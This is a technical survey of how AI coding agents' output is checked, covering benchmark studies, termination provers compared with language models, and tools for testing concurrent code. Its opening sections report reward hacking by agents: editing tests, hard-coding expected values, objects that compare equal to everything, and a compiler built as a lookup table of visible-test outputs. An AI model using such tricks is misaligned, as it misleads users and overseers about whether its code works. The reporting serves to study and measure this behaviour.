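For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four experienced open-source developers reviewed 296 AI-written code contributions. After adjusting for noise in the reviewers' decisions, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, many of the rejected contributions had functional errors, so style was not the only reason for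 rejection. METR cautions that the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to feedback.

These studies count wrong programs that pass, but they don't show whether an agent was aiming at the tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed an experiment to show this in *ImpossibleBench*. They edited tests to contradict the task description, then told agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions. In one version they changed a single expected value, and in the other they kept the original check and added one that contradicts it.

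GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in the first version and 54% in the second. It passed only 2.9% of the short puzzles with one changed value. Some agents edited the tests. Others recognised the test input and returned the expected value, counted calls so that the same call could return two different answers, or returned an object that compares as equal to everything. The 54% is clearer evidence of cheating than the 76%, because an agent might mistake one odd test for the real requirement, but it is hard to write code in good faith that satisfies two contradictory checks.

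The rates depended heavily on the setup. On the contradictory puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 the option to hand the problem to a human cut its rate from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Newer models still take shortcuts in other settings. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules in 12.6% of 475 runs in cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

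Agents can also fit the tests without cheating. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 tasks that range from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden query does both. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates grew with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, although the fit was loose.

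In the most extreme case, Codex submitted a C compiler that looked up stored answers instead of compiling code. The agent had run the visible test programs through a real compiler and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a compiler that actually compiled code, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure that chose among attempts kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

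Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", which means raising a score without doing the intended task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reserves the term for solutions that copy values from the visible tests or return fixed answers. The narrower use seems better, since the database's faults are ordinary bugs that the visible tests were too weak to reveal.

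### What stronger tests achieve

Stronger tests improve the odds that passing code is correct. In the table above, cutting q from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the share of passing code that is wrong from 29% to under 4%. Zhao and colleagues added tests that combine features to the visible suite. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database and barely changed on several other tasks. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands on closely connected code. The researchers conclude that richer tests help an agent that could do the work but lacked the feedback, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

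Better models help too. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them. OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If most of that rise is real, it resembles moving from the first row of the table to the third, where a far smaller share of the programs that pass the same tests are wrong.

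An extra test suite helps only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. If two suites each pass one wrong program in ten and their errors are independent, only one wrong program in a hundred passes both, which is as good as cutting q to 0.01. The second suite adds nothing if both miss the same programs, a particular risk when one agent writes both the code and its tests. A hundred more tests from the agent that wrote the download worker, based on the same assumptions, would still not include a hostile file name.

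## Tests of termination provers and language models on the same programs

A termination prover analyzes code and tries to prove either that every run ends or that some run never does, without anyone having to choose test inputs. No tool can settle this for all programs, so a prover may also return "unknown". Language models can attempt the same task by reading the code, and researchers have tested both on the same programs.

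A two-line loop is enough to show how the proofs work. Here x and y are integers that can start at any value:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
```

### How a prover shows that a loop ends

Suppose y is at least 1. Then x falls on every pass, and the loop stops once x is no longer positive, so x is a ranking function. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give the general conditions. A function f from program states to whole numbers is a ranking function if every pass, from state s to state s′, satisfies

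f(s) ≥ 0 and f(s) > f(s′).

If f starts at 50, the loop can make at most 51 passes.

To check a ranking function, the prover uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. The solver searches for a counterexample, which here would be integers x > 0 and y ≥ 1 for which x is negative or x − y is at least x. There are none, so the proof covers every such starting value at once. To find a ranking function, many provers start from a template such as ax + by + c and have the solver look for suitable coefficients. If no function of that shape works, the prover has to try another template.

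A ranking function f also turns a liveness question into a safety question, because a single pass through the loop that fails to lower f refutes the claim that every pass lowers it. Tools built to check safety properties can therefore handle much of a termination proof. An agent can add the claim to its code as an assertion and run the code to test it.

### Loops that need more than one quantity

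Li and colleagues use an example with one extra line:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

If x starts at 1 and y at −3, x takes the values 1, 4, 6, 7, 7, 6, 4, 1 and −3. It rises at first, but y keeps increasing, so x must eventually fall below 1.

No function of the form ax + by + c proves that the loop terminates. Each pass lowers the function by ay − b. If a is not zero, the function rises for some values of y. If a is zero, the function falls only if b is negative, and then a large enough y makes the function negative while x is still positive.

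The pair (−y, x) does work as a multiphase ranking function. The quantity −y falls on every pass until it is negative, and from then on y is positive, so x falls. A lexicographic ranking function instead uses a list of numbers compared in dictionary order. On each pass, the first number that changes must fall, later ones may rise, and none may be negative when the pass begins.

Large programs often need a looser kind of argument. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (Ben-Amram, Genaim and Ouaknine, 2025) describes it as splitting the proof into parts, roughly one for each cycle in the program. The prover lists several quantities, each with a lower limit, and shows that at least one of them has fallen between any two visits to the start of the loop, however many passes apart. This is called a disjunctive transition invariant. It proves termination because, by Ramsey's theorem,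 a result in combinatorics, an endless run would contain an endless series of visits at which the same quantity kept falling.

Checking each pass on its own would not be enough to prove that a loop terminates. For example, a loop might run while x and y are both positive, and on each pass move one unit from x to y or from y to x. Every pass lowers one of the variables, but a run that alternates between the moves can go on forever.

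The best-known provers organise the search differently:

- Terminator and its successor T2 build up the list of quantities. A safety checker searches for a cycle on which none of them falls. If it finds one, the prover looks for a ranking function for that cycle, adds it to the list and searches again.
- Ultimate Automizer, or UAutomizer, takes one path that might be endless and proves that it ends. It then uses automata to describe all the paths that end for the same reason, and removes them from consideration. The program terminates if no paths remain.
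- AProVE translates the program into rules that update integers, and calls a second tool, KoAT, which works out bounds on their running time.

### How a prover shows that a loop never ends

To prove non-termination, a prover looks for a recurrent set, which *Termination analysis with interpolation-based transition invariant generation* (2026) describes as a set of states from which execution cannot escape. The prover must show that some run reaches the set, that every state in it keeps the loop going, and that a pass through the loop from any of these states can lead to another state in the set.

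For the two-line loop, the states with x > 0 and y ≤ 0 form a recurrent set, because y never changes and subtracting a zero or negative y keeps x positive. Over the mathematical integers, the loop diverges (runs forever) for exactly these starting values.

A recurrent set can be infinite, so this method also handles loops that never repeat a state. One example is the Python loop that starts x at 0, adds 3 each time and stops when x equals 10. The multiples of 3 are a recurrent set for this loop, because adding 3 to a multiple of 3 gives another multiple of 3, and 10 is not one.

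The result can change when integers wrap around. Suppose the two-line loop uses 32-bit integers and starts with x = 1 and y = −1. After about 2.1 billion passes, x wraps from 2,147,483,647 to −2,147,483,648 and the loop ends. Every other negative y also ends the loop, because no single step is large enough to skip all the values that stop it. With wrap-around, the loop runs forever only when x is positive and y is 0.

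Wrap-around can also make a loop endless. The loop "while i ≤ n, add 1 to i" always ends if i and n are mathematical integers, with n − i as its ranking function. If they are 32-bit integers and n is the largest one, i can never exceed n, and the loop runs forever.

A termination proof over the mathematical integers is reliable for real code only if a separate proof shows that nothing overflows. Li and colleagues ignore overflow and leave it to a separate safety check, and Ben-Amram and colleagues don't model machine integers either. An agent that uses such a prover should check which arithmetic the prover assumes.

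### Language models on the competition's programs

SV-COMP, the yearly Competition on Software Verification, gives provers a common set of programs and scoring rules. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on the 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025. About two thirds of the programs end on every input.

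A model could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". If it answered "does not terminate", it also had to supply a witness, which is evidence that a separate program can check. Here the witness was a graph of program steps containing a cycle, and UAutomizer checked whether the program could follow that cycle forever.

The scoring deliberately penalizes wrong answers more than it rewards correct ones. A correct "terminates" scores 2 points. A correct "does not terminate" scores 1 if the witness passes the check and 0 otherwise. "Unknown" also scores 0. An incorrect "does not terminate" loses 16 points, and an incorrect "terminates" loses 32. Answering "terminates" therefore has a higher expected score than "unknown" only if the probability of being right is above 32/34, or about 94%.

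Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers per program from each model. They scored the models on single answers and also under a stricter rule, which made the result "unknown" unless ten answers agreed. The provers' scores are from the 2025 competition.

| System | Score from single answers | Score when ten answers must agree |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON (prover) | 3,685 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
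| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer (prover) | 3,334 | – |
| CWM (Meta's open-weight model) | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| AProVE (prover) | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The maximum score was 4,079. With the ten-answer rule, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below only PROTON, but with single answers both scored below UAutomizer. GPT-5 rarely answered "unknown", and its ten answers disagreed on only 3% of programs. Qwen3-32B's answers disagreed on 23%, and it would have lost most of its score if those cases had not been changed to "unknown".

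These are strong results for general-purpose models with no tuning for the task, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. But the models were not official entrants, and their computing use is not comparable with that of the provers, which had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

### Correct verdicts without valid proofs

Only about 41% of GPT-5's correct non-termination verdicts came with a valid witness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well, and the other models' rates ranged from 25% to 31%. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so its failures were in the content of the witnesses. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, while Sultan and colleagues used only one.

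The models didn't have to supply a proof for "terminates" verdicts. Termination proofs don't affect competition scores either, because validators now examine them only in a demonstration mode (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). In the 2025 set, about four fifths of the available points were for terminating programs, before the organisers' weighting by category. The scores therefore mostly measure how often a verdict matches the known answer.

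PROTON, which leads in these tests, can earn points without a proof. According to Sultan and colleagues, its reports of non-termination are sound because it detects non-termination by finding loop states that recur. When it finds none, it falls back on "high-confidence" checks that the program terminates, which are weaker than a proof. An agent working on new code has no answer key, so it needs a proof to know whether a verdict is correct.

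The models did worse on longer programs. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly declared terminating averaged about 13,500 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with about 4,400 for those it correctly declared terminating. Among its correct non-termination verdicts, the programs averaged about 10,400 tokens when the witness failed and 4,900 when it passed. Sultan and colleagues treat length as a rough stand-in for complexity and don't claim that it causes the errors.

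GPT-5 also did poorly on concurrency, failing on 15% of one group of multi-threaded programs, mostly by claiming that a terminating program might run forever. It did even worse on a few small groups, including simplified code from the OpenSSL encryption library, where it failed on every program. It failed on 1.3% of the largest group of programs in the benchmark, and almost never on simple loops, arrays and recursion.

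Because the benchmark is public, the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results. They note that renaming functions and variables didn't hurt performance, but that test used a different, simpler benchmark. They also note that performance fell on longer programs, but this is weak evidence because shorter programs are also easier to memorise. Their best evidence is that models also did well when asked for a kind of witness that was not available online.

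### Divergence preconditions

That new witness is a divergence precondition, a logical formula that describes which inputs make a program run forever. It is sound if every input that satisfies it diverges, complete if every diverging input satisfies it, and exact if it is both.

For the two-line loop over the mathematical integers, "x > 0 and y ≤ 0" is exact. The formula "x > 0 and y = 0" is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out negative y. "y ≤ 0" is complete but not sound, since the loop never starts when x is −1. With wrap-around integers, "x > 0 and y = 0" is exact.

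Sultan and colleagues wrote exact preconditions by hand for 40 short non-terminating programs, each with at most two inputs. They used the solver Z3 to check whether a model's formula was logically equivalent to theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an equivalent formula on 87% of first attempts and a valid graph on 80%. On 40 harder programs with products and squares, 77% of its formulas were right. Most errors were formulas that left out conditions from before the loop or that were sound but incomplete.

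The new format helped, but program length and difficulty seem to matter more. Claude produced a valid graph 40% of the time across all the non-terminating programs in the benchmark, half its rate on the 40 short ones.

A formula is also easier for a person to read, and an agent can test it by running the program on inputs that satisfy it. If any run halts, the formula is unsound. Proving the formula sound still requires something like a recurrent set, because in ordinary use there is no hand-written answer to compare it with.

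Sultan and colleagues write that conventional verifiers don't offer this kind of output, but at least one tool does something close. *ReFuncTion* (Moussaoui Remil and Urban, 2026) describes an analyser that infers ranking functions together with preconditions that guarantee termination. For the two-line loop, "x ≤ 0 or y ≥ 1" would be such a precondition. Inputs outside an inferred precondition may still terminate, so its negation isn't always a sound precondition for divergence.

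### The 2026 competition

PROTON also won the termination category in 2026. It scored 3,368 out of a possible 3,734 points on 2,146 programs, ahead of UAutomizer with 2,616 and AProVE with 2,077 (SV-COMP, 2026). These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025 because the set of programs changed.

The ranking depends heavily on the type of program. SV-COMP scores termination separately for some real software. On 215 tasks from Linux device drivers, UAutomizer scored 201 of a possible 257 points and PROTON scored 37. On 32 tasks that use uthash, a hash-table library, PROTON scored 54 of 64 and UAutomizer scored 0. Yet the website of Ultimate, the framework UAutomizer belongs to, lists UAutomizer as the overall winner of every SV-COMP from 2023 to 2026. These results give an agent good reason to try a second prover when the first returns "unknown".

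### Models that propose and solvers that check

Finding a ranking function takes some invention, but a solver can check one routinely. Li and colleagues' system, RAINFALL, therefore has a language model propose a ranking function, which UAutomizer then checks for every possible run.

RAINFALL first marks four places in the program where the model may add code. The added code declares extra variables for the ranking function, saves the function's old value at the start of each pass, computes the new value at the end and asserts that the value has decreased. Three checks follow, each catching a different kind of mistake.

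For the loop that also adds 1 to y, one candidate had a valid ranking function but replaced `x = x - y` with `x = x - 1`, so the proof was for a different program. RAINFALL detects such changes by comparing the structure of the candidate's code with that of the original. Another candidate used the correct pair, (−y, x), but left out the assertion that x falls once y is positive. A loop that never ends could have passed the remaining assertions, so RAINFALL also checks that every required assertion is present.

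A third candidate, (−y, x − 2), had every required assertion, but one was false. UAutomizer found the counterexample x = 1 and y = 1, where both quantities are negative although the loop still has an iteration left. RAINFALL sent the counterexample back to the model, which corrected the pair to (−y, x).

Li and colleagues tested RAINFALL on two benchmark suites with 358 terminating C programs in total, some of which appear in both. Using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and up to six queries per program, RAINFALL proved that 333 terminate. PROTON proved 311, UAutomizer by itself 283, and AProVE 282. RAINFALL and PROTON together proved 346. PROTON now includes a small fine-tuned language model, but that model proved only 15 by itself.

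Most of the successes came within two queries, with 302 programs proved on the first and 321 by the second. Detailed feedback helped a little. On the suite of 170 programs, RAINFALL proved 161 with detailed feedback and 155 when the feedback showed only that the answer had failed. The total on that suite rose to 163 with GPT-5.5 and was 160 with Claude Opus 4.7.

Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. On one program, UAutomizer ran out of memory while searching for a proof, and three other conventional tools also failed. The model proposed a simple linear formula, N − x + 4 − 4z, and UAutomizer verified it. But checking can also take too long. For three of the nine failures on the 170-program suite, the model's candidate was valid, but UAutomizer could verify it only when given ten minutes per check instead of one.

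The benchmarks are public, so the model may have seen some of these programs in training. Its success rate is therefore less certain to carry over to new code, but any proof that passes the check is valid, even if the model learned it in training. More importantly, RAINFALL handles only programs with a single loop and ignores overflow. Every test program also terminates, so the experiment doesn't show how the system would deal with an endless loop. To cover that case, an agent would need to search for a recurrent set at the same time as a termination proof.

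### What the test programs leave out

SV-COMP programs are mostly small and self-contained, with a main function and a few helpers. Much of the code that agents write is different.

Many services are supposed to run forever. The download worker's outer loop should keep taking jobs until someone stops it, so a report of non-termination there doesn't indicate a bug. Each job should end, however, so the agent should run the prover on the body of the loop. Showing that every job is eventually run takes a different kind of proof, like the progress proofs that engineers write for distributed systems.

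Real programs also call libraries and network services whose code the prover may not have. In the competition, special functions stand in for outside input and may return any value. If an agent treats the worker's `fetch` the same way, the prover can find the endless retry at once, because the states where `reply.ok` is false form a recurrent set. The prover's report is correct if the server may fail forever, but a false alarm if something outside the code guarantees that the server recovers, so someone has to decide which assumption is right.

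Another limit is that all of Sultan and colleagues' programs are in C, while agents often write Python or JavaScript. They cite earlier tests in which CWM and Qwen3 did well on a simplified set of programs translated into Python, but that is little evidence of how the models would do on large Python projects. They also cite Raad, Vanegue and O'Hearn, who searched repositories with millions of lines of code for loops that definitely run forever, but didn't try to prove that the other loops end.

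### What an agent should do with "unknown"

An "unknown" means only that the prover found no proof either way within its limits. The agent should record the requirement as unsettled, just as the competition neither rewards nor penalises an "unknown". Counting it as a pass would favour code too tangled for the prover to analyse, while counting it as a failure would push the agent to rewrite correct code.

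The agent can then try a second prover, allow more time, or propose a ranking function for the prover to check. It can also change the code to make the proof easy. For example, if the worker gives up after five fetches, 5 minus the number of fetches so far is a ranking function for the retry loop, and almost any prover could find it. If the agent still can't tell whether a loop terminates, it should tell the user which loop and set a time limit that stops it at run time.

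When a prover reports non-termination, the agent should run the program on an input that the witness describes, such as x = 1 and y = 0 for the two-line loop. If the run halts, the witness or the prover's model of the program is wrong. When a prover reports termination, the agent should save the proof and its assumptions about overflow and outside calls, and rerun the prover after any edit that could affect the loop.

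## Experiments on concurrent code

A program with one thread and fixed inputs normally does the same thing on every run. With several threads, the result can also depend on the order in which the operating system runs their steps. Each possible order is called an interleaving, and a test run tries one of them. Two threads of ten steps each have 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 interleavings, and a third thread of ten steps raises the number to about 5.6 trillion.

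### A lost update, step by step

The table traces one interleaving that causes the download worker's lost update. The counter is at 7 when workers A and B each finish a job.

| Step | Worker A | Worker B | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 7 | | 7 |
| 2 | | reads 7 | 7 |
| 3 | adds 1 to get 8 | | 7 |
| 4 | writes 8 | | 8 |
| 5 | | adds 1 to get 8 | 8 |
| 6 | | writes 8 | 8 |

These six steps have 20 interleavings. In two of them, one worker completes all three steps before the other starts, and the counter correctly reaches 9. The other 18 lose an update.

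Nearly every run of the counter test follows one of the two harmless orders, because the three steps take nanoseconds and a download takes milliseconds. If all 20 orders were equally likely, the test would catch the bug almost at once.

In some environments the bug may never appear. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) report that tests cannot verify thread safety in two of the concurrency tasks in *CodeAssay*, their benchmark of 185 Python tasks. Standard Python has a global lock that lets only one thread execute Python code at a time, so a counter without its own lock behaves just like one with a lock. The unlocked counter could start losing updates on a Python build without the global lock. *Automated Dynamic Concurrency Analysis for Go* (2021) notes that Go's scheduler, too, might never run the faulty interleaving, even after comprehensive unit testing. Its remedy is to insert short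 random delays near the operations where threads synchronise.

### Race detectors

The two counter updates form a data race because two threads access the same memory without synchronisation and at least one of them writes. A race detector looks for the missing synchronisation, so it can report the bug even after a run where the count was correct.

ThreadSanitizer, which comes with the Clang and GCC compilers, checks memory accesses while the program runs. It gives each thread a vector clock, a list of the latest point the thread has synchronized with in every other thread. When a thread releases a lock, ThreadSanitizer saves a copy of the thread's clock with the lock, then merges that copy into the clock of the next thread to take the lock. It also stores a few recent accesses to each memory location. When a thread accesses a location, ThreadSanitizer reports a race if a stored access came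 from another thread, the current thread's clock does not cover that access, and at least one of the two accesses is a write.

In the counter test, the workers synchronise when they take jobs from the queue. Suppose workers A and B hold jobs at the same time and A updates the counter first. B took its job before that update, so B's clock does not include it. Unless the download or file code synchronises the two threads, ThreadSanitizer reports a race, even if the counter ends at 20. If B had taken its job after A returned to the queue, the queue's lock would have ordered the two updates and hidden the race from ThreadSanitizer. ThreadSanitizer would also report no race if the test had only one worker.

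Dynamic detectors depend on tests that make threads share memory, and agents often fail to write such tests. In *ConCovUp*, Cai, Fu and colleagues (2026) had agents write multi-threaded tests for nine C and C++ libraries with about a million lines of code in total. A static analysis first listed pairs of accesses to the same shared variable where at least one access was a write. A test covered a pair if two threads made those accesses at the same memory address.

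Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, covered 36.6% of the pairs on average. Telling it which pairs to aim for raised that only to 39.2%. Coverage reached 68.1% when another agent also traced each access back to the inputs that lead to it, and the system reported which pairs were still uncovered. Giving the agent the locations of the shared variables helped little until it also had a way to reach them. For the compression library zlib, many tests started several threads and called the right functions but gave each thread its own data stream, so the threads had no shared data to race on.

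The full system's tests produced 19 ThreadSanitizer warnings in five of the libraries. The coverage figure does not measure timing. A pair counts as covered if both accesses happened during a run, even if they were far apart in time and in the harmless order.

A static race detector reads the code instead of running it. RacerD, which engineers at Facebook built for Java, summarises each method by listing the fields it reads and writes and the locks it holds at each access. It then looks for two accesses to the same field that could run in parallel, at least one of them a write, with no lock in common. This doesn't require a test or any particular thread timing, and a Java version of the worker's counter would match the pattern. By default, however, RacerD examines only code with some sign of concurrent use, such as a lock or a `@ThreadSafe` annotation, so the agent would have to annotate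 the class. RacerD also gives up some coverage to keep false alarms low, so a clean report does not prove that the code is free of races.

Neither kind of detector catches every lost update. An agent might respond to a race report like this:

```
lock;   v = completed;   unlock
v = v + 1
lock;   completed = v;   unlock
```

Every access now holds the lock, so the data race is gone, but two workers can still both read 7 and both write 8. This is an atomicity violation, in which another thread runs between steps that should execute as a unit. The correct repair holds the lock from the read to the write. An agent whose goal is to have the race detector report no races could stop at the version that still has this bug. To find the bug, it needs a way to try other interleavings.

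### Controlled scheduling

In controlled scheduling, a test tool chooses which thread runs next. It pauses each thread at scheduling points, such as shared-memory accesses and lock operations, and lets one thread continue at a time. The tool records its choices, so it can replay a failing run exactly. After repairing the code, an agent can rerun it in the order that failed, rather than assume that an ordinary run would have triggered the bug again.

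*Fray* (2025) describes a tool of this kind for Java. A developer annotates an existing JUnit test, and Fray runs it repeatedly under a chosen search strategy or replays a saved interleaving.

Probabilistic concurrency testing, or PCT, is a strategy with a proven minimum chance of success. It works as follows for a program with at most n threads and k steps in total:

1. Give each thread a random priority.
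2. Choose d − 1 of the k steps at random as change points.
3. Always run the highest-priority thread that is able to run.
4. At each change point, drop the running thread's priority below all the starting priorities.

The number d is the depth of the bug that the tester is looking for, meaning the smallest number of ordering constraints that guarantee the failure. As *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (2012) states the result, each run finds a bug of depth d with probability at least

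1/(n·k^(d−1)).

Roughly, 1/n is the chance that the right thread starts with the lowest priority, and each factor of 1/k is the chance that a change point falls on the right step.

The lost update has depth 2, because it happens whenever A reads before B writes and B reads before A writes. With two threads of ten steps each, n is 2 and k is 20, so each run has at least a 1/40 chance of exposing it. After 119 runs, the chance of having missed it every time is below 5%.

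The actual probability of losing an update is higher in this case. The higher-priority thread runs first, and an update is lost if the single change point falls between that thread's read and its write. If the read, add and write are consecutive steps, two of the 20 possible change points fall there, so the probability is 1/10.

The guarantee weakens quickly as programs grow. With five threads and 10,000 steps, the bound for a depth-2 bug is one in 50,000, and it takes about 150,000 runs to bring the chance of a miss below 5%. For a depth-3 bug, the bound is one in 500 million. Passing runs under PCT still support a firmer conclusion than ordinary repeated runs, because PCT guarantees a minimum failure rate for bugs of a given depth, while under the operating system's scheduler that rate could be almost zero.

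The guarantee covers only bugs that the test's inputs can trigger and orders that the tool can control. Some scheduling strategies can also make a correct program hang. *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) warns that a random-priority strategy can starve a thread that draws a low priority, while picking threads by a random walk is unlikely to delay any of them for long. If another thread loops until the starved thread sets a flag, it could loop indefinitely. An agent that sees a hang under controlled scheduling should therefore check whether it also occurs under a fair strategy.

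### Checking every order within bounds

Java PathFinder is a model checker, a tool that systematically explores the possible orders of the threads' steps. It runs a Java program in its own virtual machine and saves the program's state wherever more than one thread could run next. When it reaches the end of one order, it returns to a saved state and tries another thread. It also skips states it has already visited. Two threads of ten steps each can run in 184,756 different orders, but they have only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, so the checker has few distinct states to visit if the threads never affect each other's data. Ten such threads have about 26 billion combinations, so the search needs bounds.

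In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) used Java PathFinder to grade concurrent programs written by 23 language models. They took 43 problems from a standard textbook and added 72 variants, which Gemini wrote and they checked by hand. For each of the 115 problems, a model had to write a complete Java program from the description alone. A program passed if it compiled and Java PathFinder reported no violation.

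Each problem fixed a small number of threads and loop iterations. The checker stopped at ten times the depth that the reference solution needed, or when its time ran out. The sample configuration sets the time limit at nine seconds. Huang and colleagues argue that more threads or iterations would not introduce new kinds of behaviour. That is plausible for a shared counter, but limits this small would exclude a bug that needs a full queue or a fourth thread.

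GPT-5 did best, solving 77% of the problems on the first try and 91% within three tries. Claude Opus 4.1 came second, with 68% on the first try. The reported totals across all models are 77 races and 68 deadlocks, but the figures for individual models add up to only 71 and 47. On either count, these bugs were a small part of the failures, since nearly half of the 2,645 first-try programs did not compile. GPT-5, which is more representative of current agents than the weak models tested, had six races and two deadlocks in its 115 programs.

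Huang and colleagues did not measure how many of the rejected programs would have passed ordinary tests, so *CONCUR* does not show how often running the code would have misled an agent. Some of the bugs would have been obvious in an ordinary run. In their sample deadlock report, two pool threads wait for more work after the main program has finished, apparently because nothing shut the pool down. The checker found this deadlock on the first path it explored. Such a run would probably have hung too, and a sandbox would have reported a timeout.

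The pass verdicts were fairly reliable. Huang and colleagues examined 115 of the 829 programs that passed and judged 106 of them correct, a precision of 92%. Of the other nine, four passed wrong values between threads and two had threads that never interacted. In one of those two, each thread created its own copy of an object they should have shared. The audit did not cover rejected programs, and some rejections may be unfair. The benchmark counts a run as a failure when the checker itself stops early, which accounted for 15 of Claude Opus 4.1's 37 failures.

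Java PathFinder reported no starvation, but it checks only for threads that never run. It would miss the download worker's starved job, because every worker thread stays busy while the job waits. It also misses livelock, in which threads keep reacting to one another without making progress.

### Agents that run their parallel code

The models in *CONCUR* could not run their programs. In *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?*, Bantel, Roth and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models a compiler, a small sample input and up to two hours per program. Each model wrote seven numerical routines in C++, once as a serial program and once in each of four frameworks for parallel tasks. Bantel and colleagues then ran the 175 programs on new, much larger inputs with 1 to 64 threads.

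Of the 108 programs that agents compiled at least once, 90 were correct, compared with 5 of the 67 they never compiled. Much of that gap comes from differences between the models, since the two weakest rarely compiled anything. Parallel programs with complicated dependencies were difficult even for the three strongest models. For Cholesky factorisation, a matrix calculation whose tasks must wait for one another's results, only 4 of their 12 parallel versions were correct and actually parallel.

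Most of the errors had little to do with concurrency. Of 18 programs that gave wrong results or timed out, 7 had algorithm or indexing errors and 4 wrote their output in the wrong format. Two had missing or incorrect dependencies between tasks. In a Cholesky program, the agent had to list the memory each task uses so that the OpenMP framework could run dependent tasks in order. It listed temporary pointer variables instead of the matrix blocks they pointed to, so nothing enforced the order of the tasks. Another program deadlocked because it waited for a task it never created.

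Seven programs from one model passed the correctness check although they contained no parallelism. Some were serial loops, and others submitted the whole calculation as a single task. Such code cannot have a race, so tests of its output will always favour it over a parallel version with a rare bug. An agent asked for parallel code should also check how many tasks run at once.

The grading can miss rare failures, just as an agent's own tests can. It runs each program twice at each of seven thread counts, and a program that fails once in a thousand runs would pass all 14 runs almost 99% of the time. The study therefore gives a lower limit on the number of concurrency bugs.

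### An agent that plans the interleaving

Random schedulers have no information about which of a program's many scheduling points matter. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) has an agent work this out from the code. The system first records which variables each thread accesses in real runs and which locks it holds. The agent reads the relevant code, proposes a possible bug, and writes a plan that lists a few events in order, sometimes with a condition on a variable. A controlled scheduler tries to follow the plan and makes all its other choices at random. If the program does not fail, the agent learns whether the planned order occurred, then revises the plan or drops the idea.

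One bug it found was in SpiderMonkey, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in the Firefox browser. The engine keeps a list of WebAssembly code blocks and a separate flag that records whether the list has anything in it. It checks for out-of-bounds memory accesses only when the flag is true. The failure happens like this:

1. The main thread removes the last code block and notes that none remain, but has not yet updated the flag.
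2. A worker thread adds a new block and sets the flag to true.
3. The worker makes an out-of-bounds access, which the engine catches correctly.
4. The main thread resumes and sets the flag to false.
5. The worker makes another out-of-bounds access. The engine skips the check and crashes.

A lock guards the list and the flag is an atomic variable, so there is no data race for a race detector to report. The agent's first plan required only that step 2 come before step 4. Every run followed that order and none crashed, because the worker added another block and corrected the flag before the next access. The crash occurred under the second plan, which included the accesses in steps 3 and 5 and required the flag to be true just before step 4.

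Zhang and colleagues compared REINS with other schedulers on RaceBench, which has 1,500 artificial bugs in 75 variants of 15 programs. Each tool had five hours per variant.

| Tool | How it chooses the order | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| REINS | follows an agent's plan, otherwise random | 769 |
| SURW | samples evenly among the orders of selected events | 731 |
| RFF | uses earlier runs to steer towards new behaviour | 645 |
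| PCT, depth 10 | random priorities with nine change points | 489 |
| Random walk | picks any available thread | 439 |
| PCT, depth 3 | random priorities with two change points | 413 |

REINS's narrow lead over SURW comes entirely from two programs, water_spatial and x264. On the other 13, SURW found 645 bugs and REINS found 634. Each tool ran only once, so chance may explain some of the difference. On 52 smaller programs with one bug each, REINS found 48 bugs, RFF 47 and SURW 46. The depth-3 version of PCT did worse than a random walk, which shows that a proven minimum chance of finding a bug is a poor guide to performance.

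The case for planning depends more on the comparison with an agent that had less help. On the five variants of x264, a plain agent with the same model and controlled scheduler found 46 of 100 bugs, and REINS found 68. REINS found 41 without the recorded accesses. Without reading the code, it found 56, because many of the conflicting accesses it then pursued were harmless. This agrees with Cai and colleagues' result that agents test concurrency much better when program analysis gives them facts they would otherwise have to guess.

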